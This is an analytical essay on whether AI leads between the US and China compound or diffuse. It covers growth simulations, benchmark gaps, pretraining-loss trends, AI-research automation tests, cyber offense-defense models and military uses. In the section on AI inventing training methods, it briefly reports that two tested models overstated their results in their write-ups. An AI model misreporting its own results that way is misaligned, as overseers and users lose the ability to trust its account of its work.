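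The stable gap also depends on scarce hardware and a low μ. If hardware were plentiful, the first condition would apply. With ρ at 0.4 and λz at −0.15, βρ is 0.08, which exceeds λxλz at 0.0225, so the gap would widen. Even with scarce hardware, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065 would be enough to make the gap widen.

Sytsma chose the range for μ to match AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4% of world output, which would put μ near 0.004. At that value, β would have to be about 5.5 for the stable gap to widen, but the range for β stops at 1. So the hardware moat requires either much heavier investment than in 2025 or technology that hardly diffuses at all.

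### What the simulations can and can't show

Since nobody knows the true parameters, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. He varied the length of the leader's head start and whether investment responds quickly or slowly to higher productivity. The shortest and longest head starts gave these results:

| Head start | Investment responds | Gap eventually closes | Gap widens but stays under a hundredfold for 20 years | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
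|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Of all the runs, about 21% converge and 51% reach the hundredfold gap. A longer head start hardly changes whether a gap closes, which depends on the feedback, but it makes a widening gap reach a hundredfold sooner. Slow investment mostly delays the result.

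Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 96% have a positive λx, meaning that technology reinforces itself. According to Sytsma's summary of the report, these runs typically take about 10 years to reach that gap, compared with 14.5 years for the other 82. The hardware moat is responsible for the gap in 80 of those 82 runs.

These percentages depend heavily on how likely self-reinforcing technology is, which the simulations assume, so it would be a mistake to read them as probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of the draws are positive, and about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs diverge whatever the other parameters are. Nearly four fifths of those runs reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the rest. If only a tenth of the draws had been positive and those rates had held, about 13% of runs would have reached a hundredfold gap instead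 of 51%.

The top of the range for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma starts with software that improves about fourfold a year, or 1.4 in natural logarithms. He assumes that automating research makes this four times faster for the leader only, that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives diffusion. That gives 0.5 × 0.25 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. But this is the yearly growth of the quality gap, whereas λx multiplies a gap that already exists. The two agree only when the gap is 1. When it is 4, which is a 55-fold advantage, a λx of 0.5 makes the gap grow four times as fast as the calculation implies.

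With λx at 0.3, a quality gap of 0.5 grows to about 10 after ten years, or a ratio of more than 20,000. After 20 years the ratio is a number with 88 digits. No economy could produce such a ratio, so the model can show whether a gap widens or closes but not how large it would get. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, the lead would level off at some very large size.

Calling a run "divergent" can also overstate how far the leader pulls ahead. In the runs that diverge without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income ends up only about 30% higher than the follower's on average. Many gaps between countries today are far larger, and a follower might have little reason to treat this one as a loss of independence. So the 79% of runs in which the gap widens include a large group in which it is still small after 20 years.

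Some of the other ranges rest on evidence from different technologies. Sytsma estimated how fast deployment gaps close from the spread of smartphones, and based the hardware range on construction times for chip factories and data centres. He had no evidence for β and ρ, so he let both run from 0 to 1. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, and it leaves out trade and any third country that might help the follower. These two omissions matter most to Davidson's argument.

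### Can the follower stop a widening gap?

Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond when the leader's income first reached five times the follower's. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's supply of chips and infrastructure and slows the leader's research. In "ecosystem containment", it limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows the share of runs in which the response kept the gap below a hundredfold for the rest of the 20 years.

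| | Weak denial | Medium denial | Strong denial | Strong containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | 3% | 6% | 12% | 1% |
| No self-reinforcing technology | 30% | 68% | 93% | 19% |

Denial works well against the hardware moat because it weakens several links in the loop at once. But when technology is self-reinforcing, even strong denial delays the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average.

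That failure follows largely from how little power Sytsma gave the follower. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so a run with a λx of 0.3 drops to 0.24 and still diverges. Strong denial can make λx negative only in runs where it starts below 0.06. Those runs make up 12% of the positive range, which is close to the share of runs that strong denial keeps from diverging. A follower that could slow the leader's research more, or copy it faster, would do better. The simulations don't test how much better, or whether any real policy could lower λx by even 0.06.

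Sytsma concludes that a weak response made early works better than a strong one made late. His results support this best when technology reinforces itself. In those runs, strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if the follower acted very early, twice as often as when it acted at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, strong denial worked about equally well from any of the early starting points, and it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. This comparison uses only about 80 runs.

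It is also unclear how a follower would deny the leader anything. In practice, the leader is the one denying access, as the United States does by restricting the chips that China can buy. A follower could do the same only if the leader depended on it, or on a country willing to take its side, for some essential part of the supply chain. The dependence that makes it costly for a leader to stop trading is therefore also the follower's best source of leverage. That leverage would shrink as the leader learned to make what it had depended on others for, so the follower would have good reason to use it early, even though it would then be hard to tell whether the gap would widen.

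## Are AI leads widening now?

If a lead in AI compounds, the gap between leader and follower should grow as AI does more of the research, but if diffusion is stronger, the gap should hold steady or shrink. Companies release new models every few weeks and several groups score them, so it looks easy to check which is happening.

A steady lag doesn't rule out compounding, partly because the lag can stay constant while the capability ratio grows, as in Forethought's growth formula. Diffusion also predicts a steady lag, so the pace of progress is more informative. Under compounding, the leader speeds up because its own AI does the research, which a follower's weaker AI can't yet do. Under diffusion, whatever sped up the leader soon speeds up the follower too.

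### How far behind are the followers?

Ahmed's report that Chinese models may fall nine months behind was a forecast, and an earlier Chinese release had suggested that they were catching up. In July 2026, the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, by far the largest model with openly downloadable weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot could choose which benchmarks to publish, but the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third, behind only those two models.

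American companies had made further progress by November 2026. Epoch AI reported in its 11 November newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on its capabilities index, five points above the previous best. The index combines 37 benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

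The table below compares a leading model from each country at four dates, using Epoch AI's published scores. The last column converts the score gap into months at 14 points a year, which is how fast Epoch AI found the top score rising after September 2024.

| Date | American model | Chinese model | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | 3 | 3 |
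| August 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3, 145.8 | 4 | 4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 8 | 7 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 8 | 7 |

On these figures the gap doubled during 2025 and then held steady into the spring of 2026. But the scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's intervals for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to 167) overlap. The gap also jumps whenever either side releases a model, and four pairs of models are too few to show much of a trend.

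A lag in months depends on how one counts it. Kimi K2.6 outscored GPT-5, which was then eight months old, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old, so its lag was between five and eight months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag of open-weight models, whose leaders are mostly Chinese, at four months, up from three in October 2025. Yet the average gap of eight points is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The mismatch may arise because followers can't yet have matched the leader's newest scores, so an average over only the scores they have matched understates the lag.

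According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found that the gap had largely closed, with the best American model leading the best Chinese one by only 2.7%. But a percentage lead on a test depends on where the scale puts its zero. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the models would be the same, but an eight-point gap would go from 5% to 13%.

Scores can also bunch near the top of a test. A model that gets 99% of the questions right and one that gets 96% look nearly equal, but the weaker model makes four times as many mistakes. This tends to make followers look closer than they are on any benchmark that leading models have nearly solved.

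Elo ratings, which come from chess, partly avoid the problem because they depend on how often one competitor beats another. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 reads an Elo chart as showing American and Chinese models improving at about the same rate, with China six to nine months behind. By mid-2026 that lag amounted to about 450 points. Under the usual Elo convention, a player rated 450 points higher wins about 13 contests out of 14, which is probably a larger gap than most people would infer from a lag of six to nine months.

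All these comparisons use models that companies have released or allowed others to test. OpenAI has an internal model that predicts text better than any it had released by November, and Chinese companies may be holding models back too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. If American companies increasingly use their best models for their own research before selling them, the public gap will understate the kind of lead that compounds.

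China's lag has not clearly grown or shrunk since 2023, though the gap in points probably widened in 2025. Neither fact is much evidence for or against compounding returns, because AI did little of the research for most of that period.

### Has progress sped up at the frontier?

The most striking evidence of acceleration concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, across an enormous collection of documents. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own record of how well its models do this. He wants developers to use the measure to agree on shared safety limits.

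Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, and then

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, so lower is better. Developers also call this score the loss. It is easier to picture as e^(−loss), the typical probability (strictly, the geometric average) that the model gave to the correct token. The losses below come from Pachocki's article, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

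| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Middle of the range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.69 | 50% |

The figure rose only from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model, so small changes in loss evidently go with large changes in what a model can do.

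In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

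The sevenfold acceleration came in the year when AI began writing most of the code at leading developers, which may mean that AI has started to speed up its own research, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and fixed the problem around March 2026, which let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once, on chips it already had. If so, OpenAI was catching up with where it would otherwise have been, and the pace will fall once it has used up the backlog.

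The record gives gw some support. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 at predicting text, despite coming out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. So part of the steep fall only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level it had already reached with GPT-4.5. The newest models are well below that level. A backlog of human ideas could explain this too, but it would have to be big.

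Mowshowitz also passes on the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss of an equally skilled model would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. A shift of that size, if OpenAI didn't correct for it, could have hidden several years of real improvement before 2026 and made the later fall look more sudden than it was.

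Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls this a drawback of using loss to set limits. Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, still finds loss an excellent research tool and has published its own curve in reply to OpenAI's. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but its score on Epoch AI's index rose by 28 points. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and from letting models reason at length before they answer.

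The index hasn't sped up by anything close to the factor of seven seen in the loss. A line that starts at 136.6 in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year passes within half a point of GPT-5.5 Pro's score in April 2026. It reaches about 167 in November, about seven points below Claude Fable 5.2's score. From April to November the best score rose at roughly 27 points a year, about double the earlier rate. That could be the start of a faster trend, but a couple of strong models can score above a trend line without changing its slope, and Epoch AI's periodic re-estimates have moved some scores by a point or two.

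Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR offered on 5 December to explain the mismatch between loss and the indexes. Models may differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, that is, from working on a problem for longer. Test scores depend on that ability and pretraining loss doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, a leader could improve its models' raw prediction very quickly and see much of the benefit only after it had also learned to train them to think for longer.

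### Earlier accelerations

AI progress also sped up in 2024, and research automation can't have caused that because AI agents could do very little research then. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, and growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40% that October. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined showed the acceleration. The exception was a set of programming puzzles that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not concentrated on.

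METR later found a second acceleration, this one at Anthropic, where progress on a version of the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain, though it found no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes that began in 2024, disputes this. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's sped up about twofold in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice. If the first change came from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the second might be the same change reaching Anthropic about a year later. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, so it seems odd to credit them with an almost identical one at Anthropic.

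This argument matters beyond Anthropic because it describes diffusion. A method gave one company a faster pace, and a rival later reached the same pace and overtook it. The rival still had to get the method to work at scale, which may be why it took a year. The argument doesn't exclude a contribution from AI. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits the same data well with one large jump, when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. With so few models, a one-off jump, a change of slope and a mixture of the two all look reasonable.

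### Can AI invent the next method?

Direct tests of AI as a researcher avoid some of these problems. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the problem.

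Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses the same two cases and contrasts them with the many tests that agents now pass, nearly all of which have answers a program can check.

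METR's tests show the same divide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's task suite to longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Even in programming, project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a well-known benchmark's tests, according to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*.

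AI agents have had some success when the goal is to improve a single number. METR (2026) found in April that four recent contributions to a public contest were credited to AI agents. The contest is to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. METR warns that the ideas may already have been in the agents' training data. The same problem spoiled Epoch AI's comparison with newer models, and it will keep coming up, because an invention can't be used to test the inventiveness of models trained after it was published.

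AI developers are progressing faster than ever, even though AI is poor at inventing methods. The simplest explanation is that AI may have contributed little to the acceleration. Reasoning models in 2024 and OpenAI's repaired pretraining in 2026 would both have sped up progress even if only humans had done the research, given enough chips.

AI could also have helped a lot without having good ideas. Suppose researchers spend half their time on engineering and half on deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, a project takes 55% as long, so research runs about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, but the even split is an invented figure, so the match isn't evidence for this explanation. Because the remaining human tasks limit the gain, the loop would keep accelerating only if AI also took over deciding what to try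 and interpreting the results, which is where it did worst in the tests.

Benjamin Todd reached a similar judgment some months earlier in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress very much.

These tests could soon be out of date. Epoch AI's covered one method and Kirgis and colleagues' covered two papers, and both used models weaker than those leading developers now have. A result of 15% might be most of the way to a breakthrough or stay at 15% for years. Even so, the tests make it hard to believe that AI invented much of what went into the models of early 2026.

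### How much of the follower's progress is copying?

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

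Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side offered a measurement. An official arguing for a crackdown has a reason to stress copying, and people close to the developers have a reason to play it down.

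If distillation explained all of the Chinese models' progress, they would stay a fairly constant distance behind, as the follower does in Gan's equation. The measured lag, which has never fallen below about four months on Epoch AI's index, fits this reasonably well. It is equally consistent with Chinese companies doing good research of their own with fewer chips, so it can't settle the disagreement among Reuters's sources.

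A leader can also stop distillation more easily than most kinds of copying, because the follower needs access to the model. If OpenAI kept its best model for internal research and sold only weaker ones, nobody could distil the best one, but OpenAI would lose sales.

Published ideas are much harder to keep from competitors. Muon, a faster way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, came out of the same public contest in which METR counted the AI agents' contributions. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot then used it to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. A ban on distillation would not have prevented that. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so American developers can study them too. Pachocki acknowledged that even his loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

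Chips don't spread in this way. Until recently, Chinese developers could use Nvidia's best chips by renting time in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

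A slower release schedule would lengthen the company's average lag even if each new model were just as close to the frontier at release. If a model is six months behind at release and its successor arrives six months later, the lag grows from six months to 12 and averages nine. With a year between releases, it grows from six months to 18 and averages 12. The extra three months equal about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index at 14 points a year, or nearly 7 points at the pace of the past few months. The slower schedule is one company's reported expectation for the worst case, and the rule is a few weeks old, so it's too early to tell whether anything like this will happen.

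The rule points to a cause of widening that the contrast between compounding and diffusion leaves out. The United States can widen the gap by slowing China down, even without any feedback in its own research. In Sytsma's terms, this would increase the hardware gap. A widening lead in 2027 would look the same on a chart whether research feedback or a slowdown in China caused it.

### Can a few years of data separate the two views?

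The lag alone isn't enough to tell whether AI leads are widening. Suppose the lag varies around its trend by about three months in either direction, which is plausible given that it has ranged from four months to 14, and that a researcher measures it eight times over three years. The 95% interval for the trend would then be about 2.6 months a year either way. The lag would have to grow from seven months to about 15 over that period before the researcher could be confident that it was growing at all. Even a constant lag wouldn't refute compounding.

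The record up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence that diffusion will keep rivals close. Followers kept up while people did nearly all the research and followers could learn from published papers and the leader's own products, and rent chips. In the previous section's invented example of copying, the gap narrowed for 24 years before it widened, so we would expect to see followers catching up at first whether or not the lead later widens.

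The year 2026 is more useful, because something changed at the leader and the followers haven't had long to respond. If OpenAI's pretraining sped up in February and the new methods take the usual seven months to spread, Chinese models should have begun to speed up in about September. Given the full range of four to 14 months, they could start anywhere from June 2026 to April 2027. Kimi K3's strong showing in July could be an early sign of this or just the result of a very large model.

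The chip rule limits what this test can show. If Chinese progress speeds up by the spring of 2027 despite the rule, that will be good evidence for diffusion. If it doesn't, nobody will be able to tell whether the cause was a shortage of chips or an American lead that had begun to compound. Evidence for compounding would come from the leading companies. Their acceleration would have to outlast any backlog of old human ideas, and their models would have to start inventing methods as good as the ones people find.

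## Is there a level of AI capability that is enough for security?

A growing lead in AI would endanger a follower only if the leader could keep making use of the extra capability. Strategists could plot damage to cities against the number of warheads delivered and see where the curve flattened. AI has no single curve like this, because a state can use the same model to run a tax office, search for software flaws and plan air strikes, and the value of a better model levels off at a different point for each task.

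### What is the best model worth to an economy?

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

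Astra was only five points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, or about four months at 14 points a year. So a lead of a few months doubled the amount of work a customer could hand over. The value curve looks very steep here, but it has to bend, because no model can complete more than 100% of the projects. Fable 5.2's odds of success are now about 2.6 times Astra's. If that ratio held while both improved, the gap would change like this:

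| Leader completes | Follower completes | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1% | 1.5 points |
| 41% | 21% | 20 points |
| 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| 99% | 97.4% | 1.6 points |

In the last row, the follower is almost level with the leader, but it still needs people for 2.6% of the projects, while the leader needs them for only 1%. If growth depends on how fast people get through the remaining work, as in the Baumol effect, the leader could still pull well ahead. More capability therefore adds little for a customer who wants a project done, but it may still add a lot for a country trying to outgrow another.

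Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured something closer to final output. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If coding activity did rise by the full 180%, 2.8 times as much coding produced 1.3 times as many releases. If further increases had the same proportional effect, doubling coding again would add only about 19% to releases. A country with a much better coding model would then get slightly more software from it, and would gain more by speeding up whatever else limits releases, such as testing or deciding what to build.

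The two results differ because one concerns whole jobs and the other a single step in a job. As models take over more whole jobs, the Remote Labor Index should become the better guide. But neither result shows that the country where a model is built gains most from it. A firm in Munich can normally buy Fable 5.2 as easily as a firm in Ohio.

How useful a lead in AI is also depends on how fast industry turns discoveries into products. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview with Reed (2026), imagined an American AI finding a new material a few months before a European one does. If a product takes 24 months to come off the production line, he said, those few months hardly matter. With a six-month lead and a new generation of products every 24 months, the follower's products are out of date a quarter of the time. If automated factories brought out a new generation every six months,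 the follower's products would always be out of date. Leicht also suggested that the leader could patent its AI's discoveries before the follower reached them, which would turn a short lead into a long one.

### When does more AI help the defender?

In cyber security, the case for "enough" comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They ask what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws in the same software. An attacker wants zero-days, meaning flaws that the people responsible for the software don't know about. Suppose the software has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, the defender finds D, and the two searches are independent. Then

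zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

When the attacker and defender both search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so nearly all of the attacker's discoveries are zero-days. When both search a lot, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can mass its troops against a gap in a thinly held front, but a defender with enough troops can cover the whole front.

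The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone has to fix it. If the defender fixes only a share q of its discoveries, the attacker can use A × (N − qD) ÷ N flaws. With 1,000 flaws and equal searching:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable if it fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 300 | 210 | 255 |
| 500 | 250 | 375 |
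| 900 | 90 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

The middle column rises and then falls, but the right-hand column only rises, as it would for any defender that fixes half or fewer of its discoveries. Better search tools would never start to favour such a defender.

If a defender does fix its flaws, its own AI capability matters more than its rival's. If it finds and fixes 300 of the 1,000 flaws while an attacker twice as capable finds 600, the attacker has 420 usable flaws. If it finds and fixes 950, the attacker has at most 50, however good its AI is, because no others remain. The defender's AI is then capable enough for security, or nearly so.

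This holds only if the defender's AI can find the same kinds of flaw as the attacker's. If a follower's model can't recognise the subtlest 100 flaws however long it runs, the leader can still exploit them, and the follower's safety again depends on its relative position. But Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may find more flaws in common than human searchers do, which would help the defender.

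Even an attacker with usable flaws has to get past several layers of protection. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out the effect of AI that lets attackers make millions of genuinely different attempts. If each of n defences fails with probability p, and an attacker makes N independent attempts, then

chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of any attack getting through to about one in a thousand over five attempts. Over a million attempts, 25 such defences keep the chance about as low. So a leader able to run a huge number of AI attackers might gain very little from their number alone.

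An increase in attackers' skill is more dangerous than an increase in their number. If a more skilful AI raised each defence's failure rate from 43% to 60%, a million attempts would have about a 94% chance of breaching all 25 defences, and the defender would need 41 for about the same protection as before. But adding 16 layers might be feasible, so a follower could perhaps make up for a gap in skill too. Lohn's result depends on the layers failing independently, and a single flaw in software that several of them share would defeat them together.

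### The surge of 2026

AI has greatly increased the amount of searching for software flaws since Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of software flaws by 13 November 2026. By another count, there were 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searching with AI.

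Attackers have not kept pace with the growth in disclosed flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that disclosures rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of flaws newly known to have been exploited rose 10%, to 495. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws researchers had found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for flaws in general.

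Two other measures have worsened. The median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Google Threat Intelligence Group, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. That is an annual rate about two thirds higher. Google and VulnCheck evidently define these flaws differently, since VulnCheck found 495 in only six months.

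Google's researchers attributed the increase mainly to attackers exploiting dangerous flaws soon after disclosure, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Attackers seem to be using AI to find these flaws by comparing software before and after a fix. The model leaves out how publishing a fix helps attackers against everyone who hasn't installed it, even as it protects everyone who has. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that haven't installed fixes and still defend at human speed, while AI removes the labour shortage that used to limit the number of attacks.

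Fixing flaws is also slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore fixed, far below the half that the adapted formula requires, though some of the reports were probably recent. Large companies can do much better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, according to Krebs on Security. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to prioritize flaws by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of their systems and the likely harm to the business, which implies that they can't fix everything at once.

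The surge therefore supports at most half of the argument. It hasn't produced the wave of attacks that the early part of the curve predicts, perhaps because attackers already had more flaws than they could use. But defenders are far from saturation. If the supply of flaws were running out, monthly disclosures should be falling, but they doubled between January and August, according to Google's figures.

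Other researchers doubt that one answer is possible. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), an earlier paper by Lohn, collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concludes that AI will strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, leans towards the view that AI will favour attackers, because the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run. An attacker can concentrate its spending on one target because it needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to protect everything. On that view, a poor country might have adequate software but lack the computing power to check it.

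### Which military tasks need the best model?

Some of the largest military gains so far came from AI that would now look weak. Späth (2026) collects several examples in *The Great AI Game*, written for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry.

| Task | Reported effect of AI | What probably limits it now |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli lists of targets in Gaza | About 100 a day, compared with 50 a year before | People to check them, reliable intelligence |
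| American targeting with the Maven system | In a test, 20 people matched a 2,000-person team | Munitions, aircraft, reliable intelligence |
| Ukrainian drones that steer themselves | They keep hitting targets when jamming cuts the link to the pilot | The number of drones |
| US Army forecasts of equipment failure | Commanders can move spare parts in advance | Parts and transport |

Späth's sources for the Israeli figures and the Maven test date from 2023 and 2024, so both gains came from systems much less capable than today's. An army that replaces 2,000 planners with 20 has already saved 99% of the labour, so a model good enough to replace the remaining 20 would save only the last 1%.

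More speed can also be dangerous. Späth reports that Maven, running Anthropic's Claude, helped American planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours in February 2026. In that war, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, although the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A better model might have noticed that the information was old, but newer information and more time to check it would have been more likely to prevent the strike.

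The drones show why how much AI capability is adequate can change. A small model on board is enough to follow a vehicle after the radio link fails, until the enemy starts using decoys that fool it. The side with the better AI may be able to design decoys faster than the other side can learn to recognize them. The value of more capability levels off in tasks whose difficulty doesn't change, such as predicting when a truck will break down, but keeps rising where an opponent with good AI is working to make the task harder.

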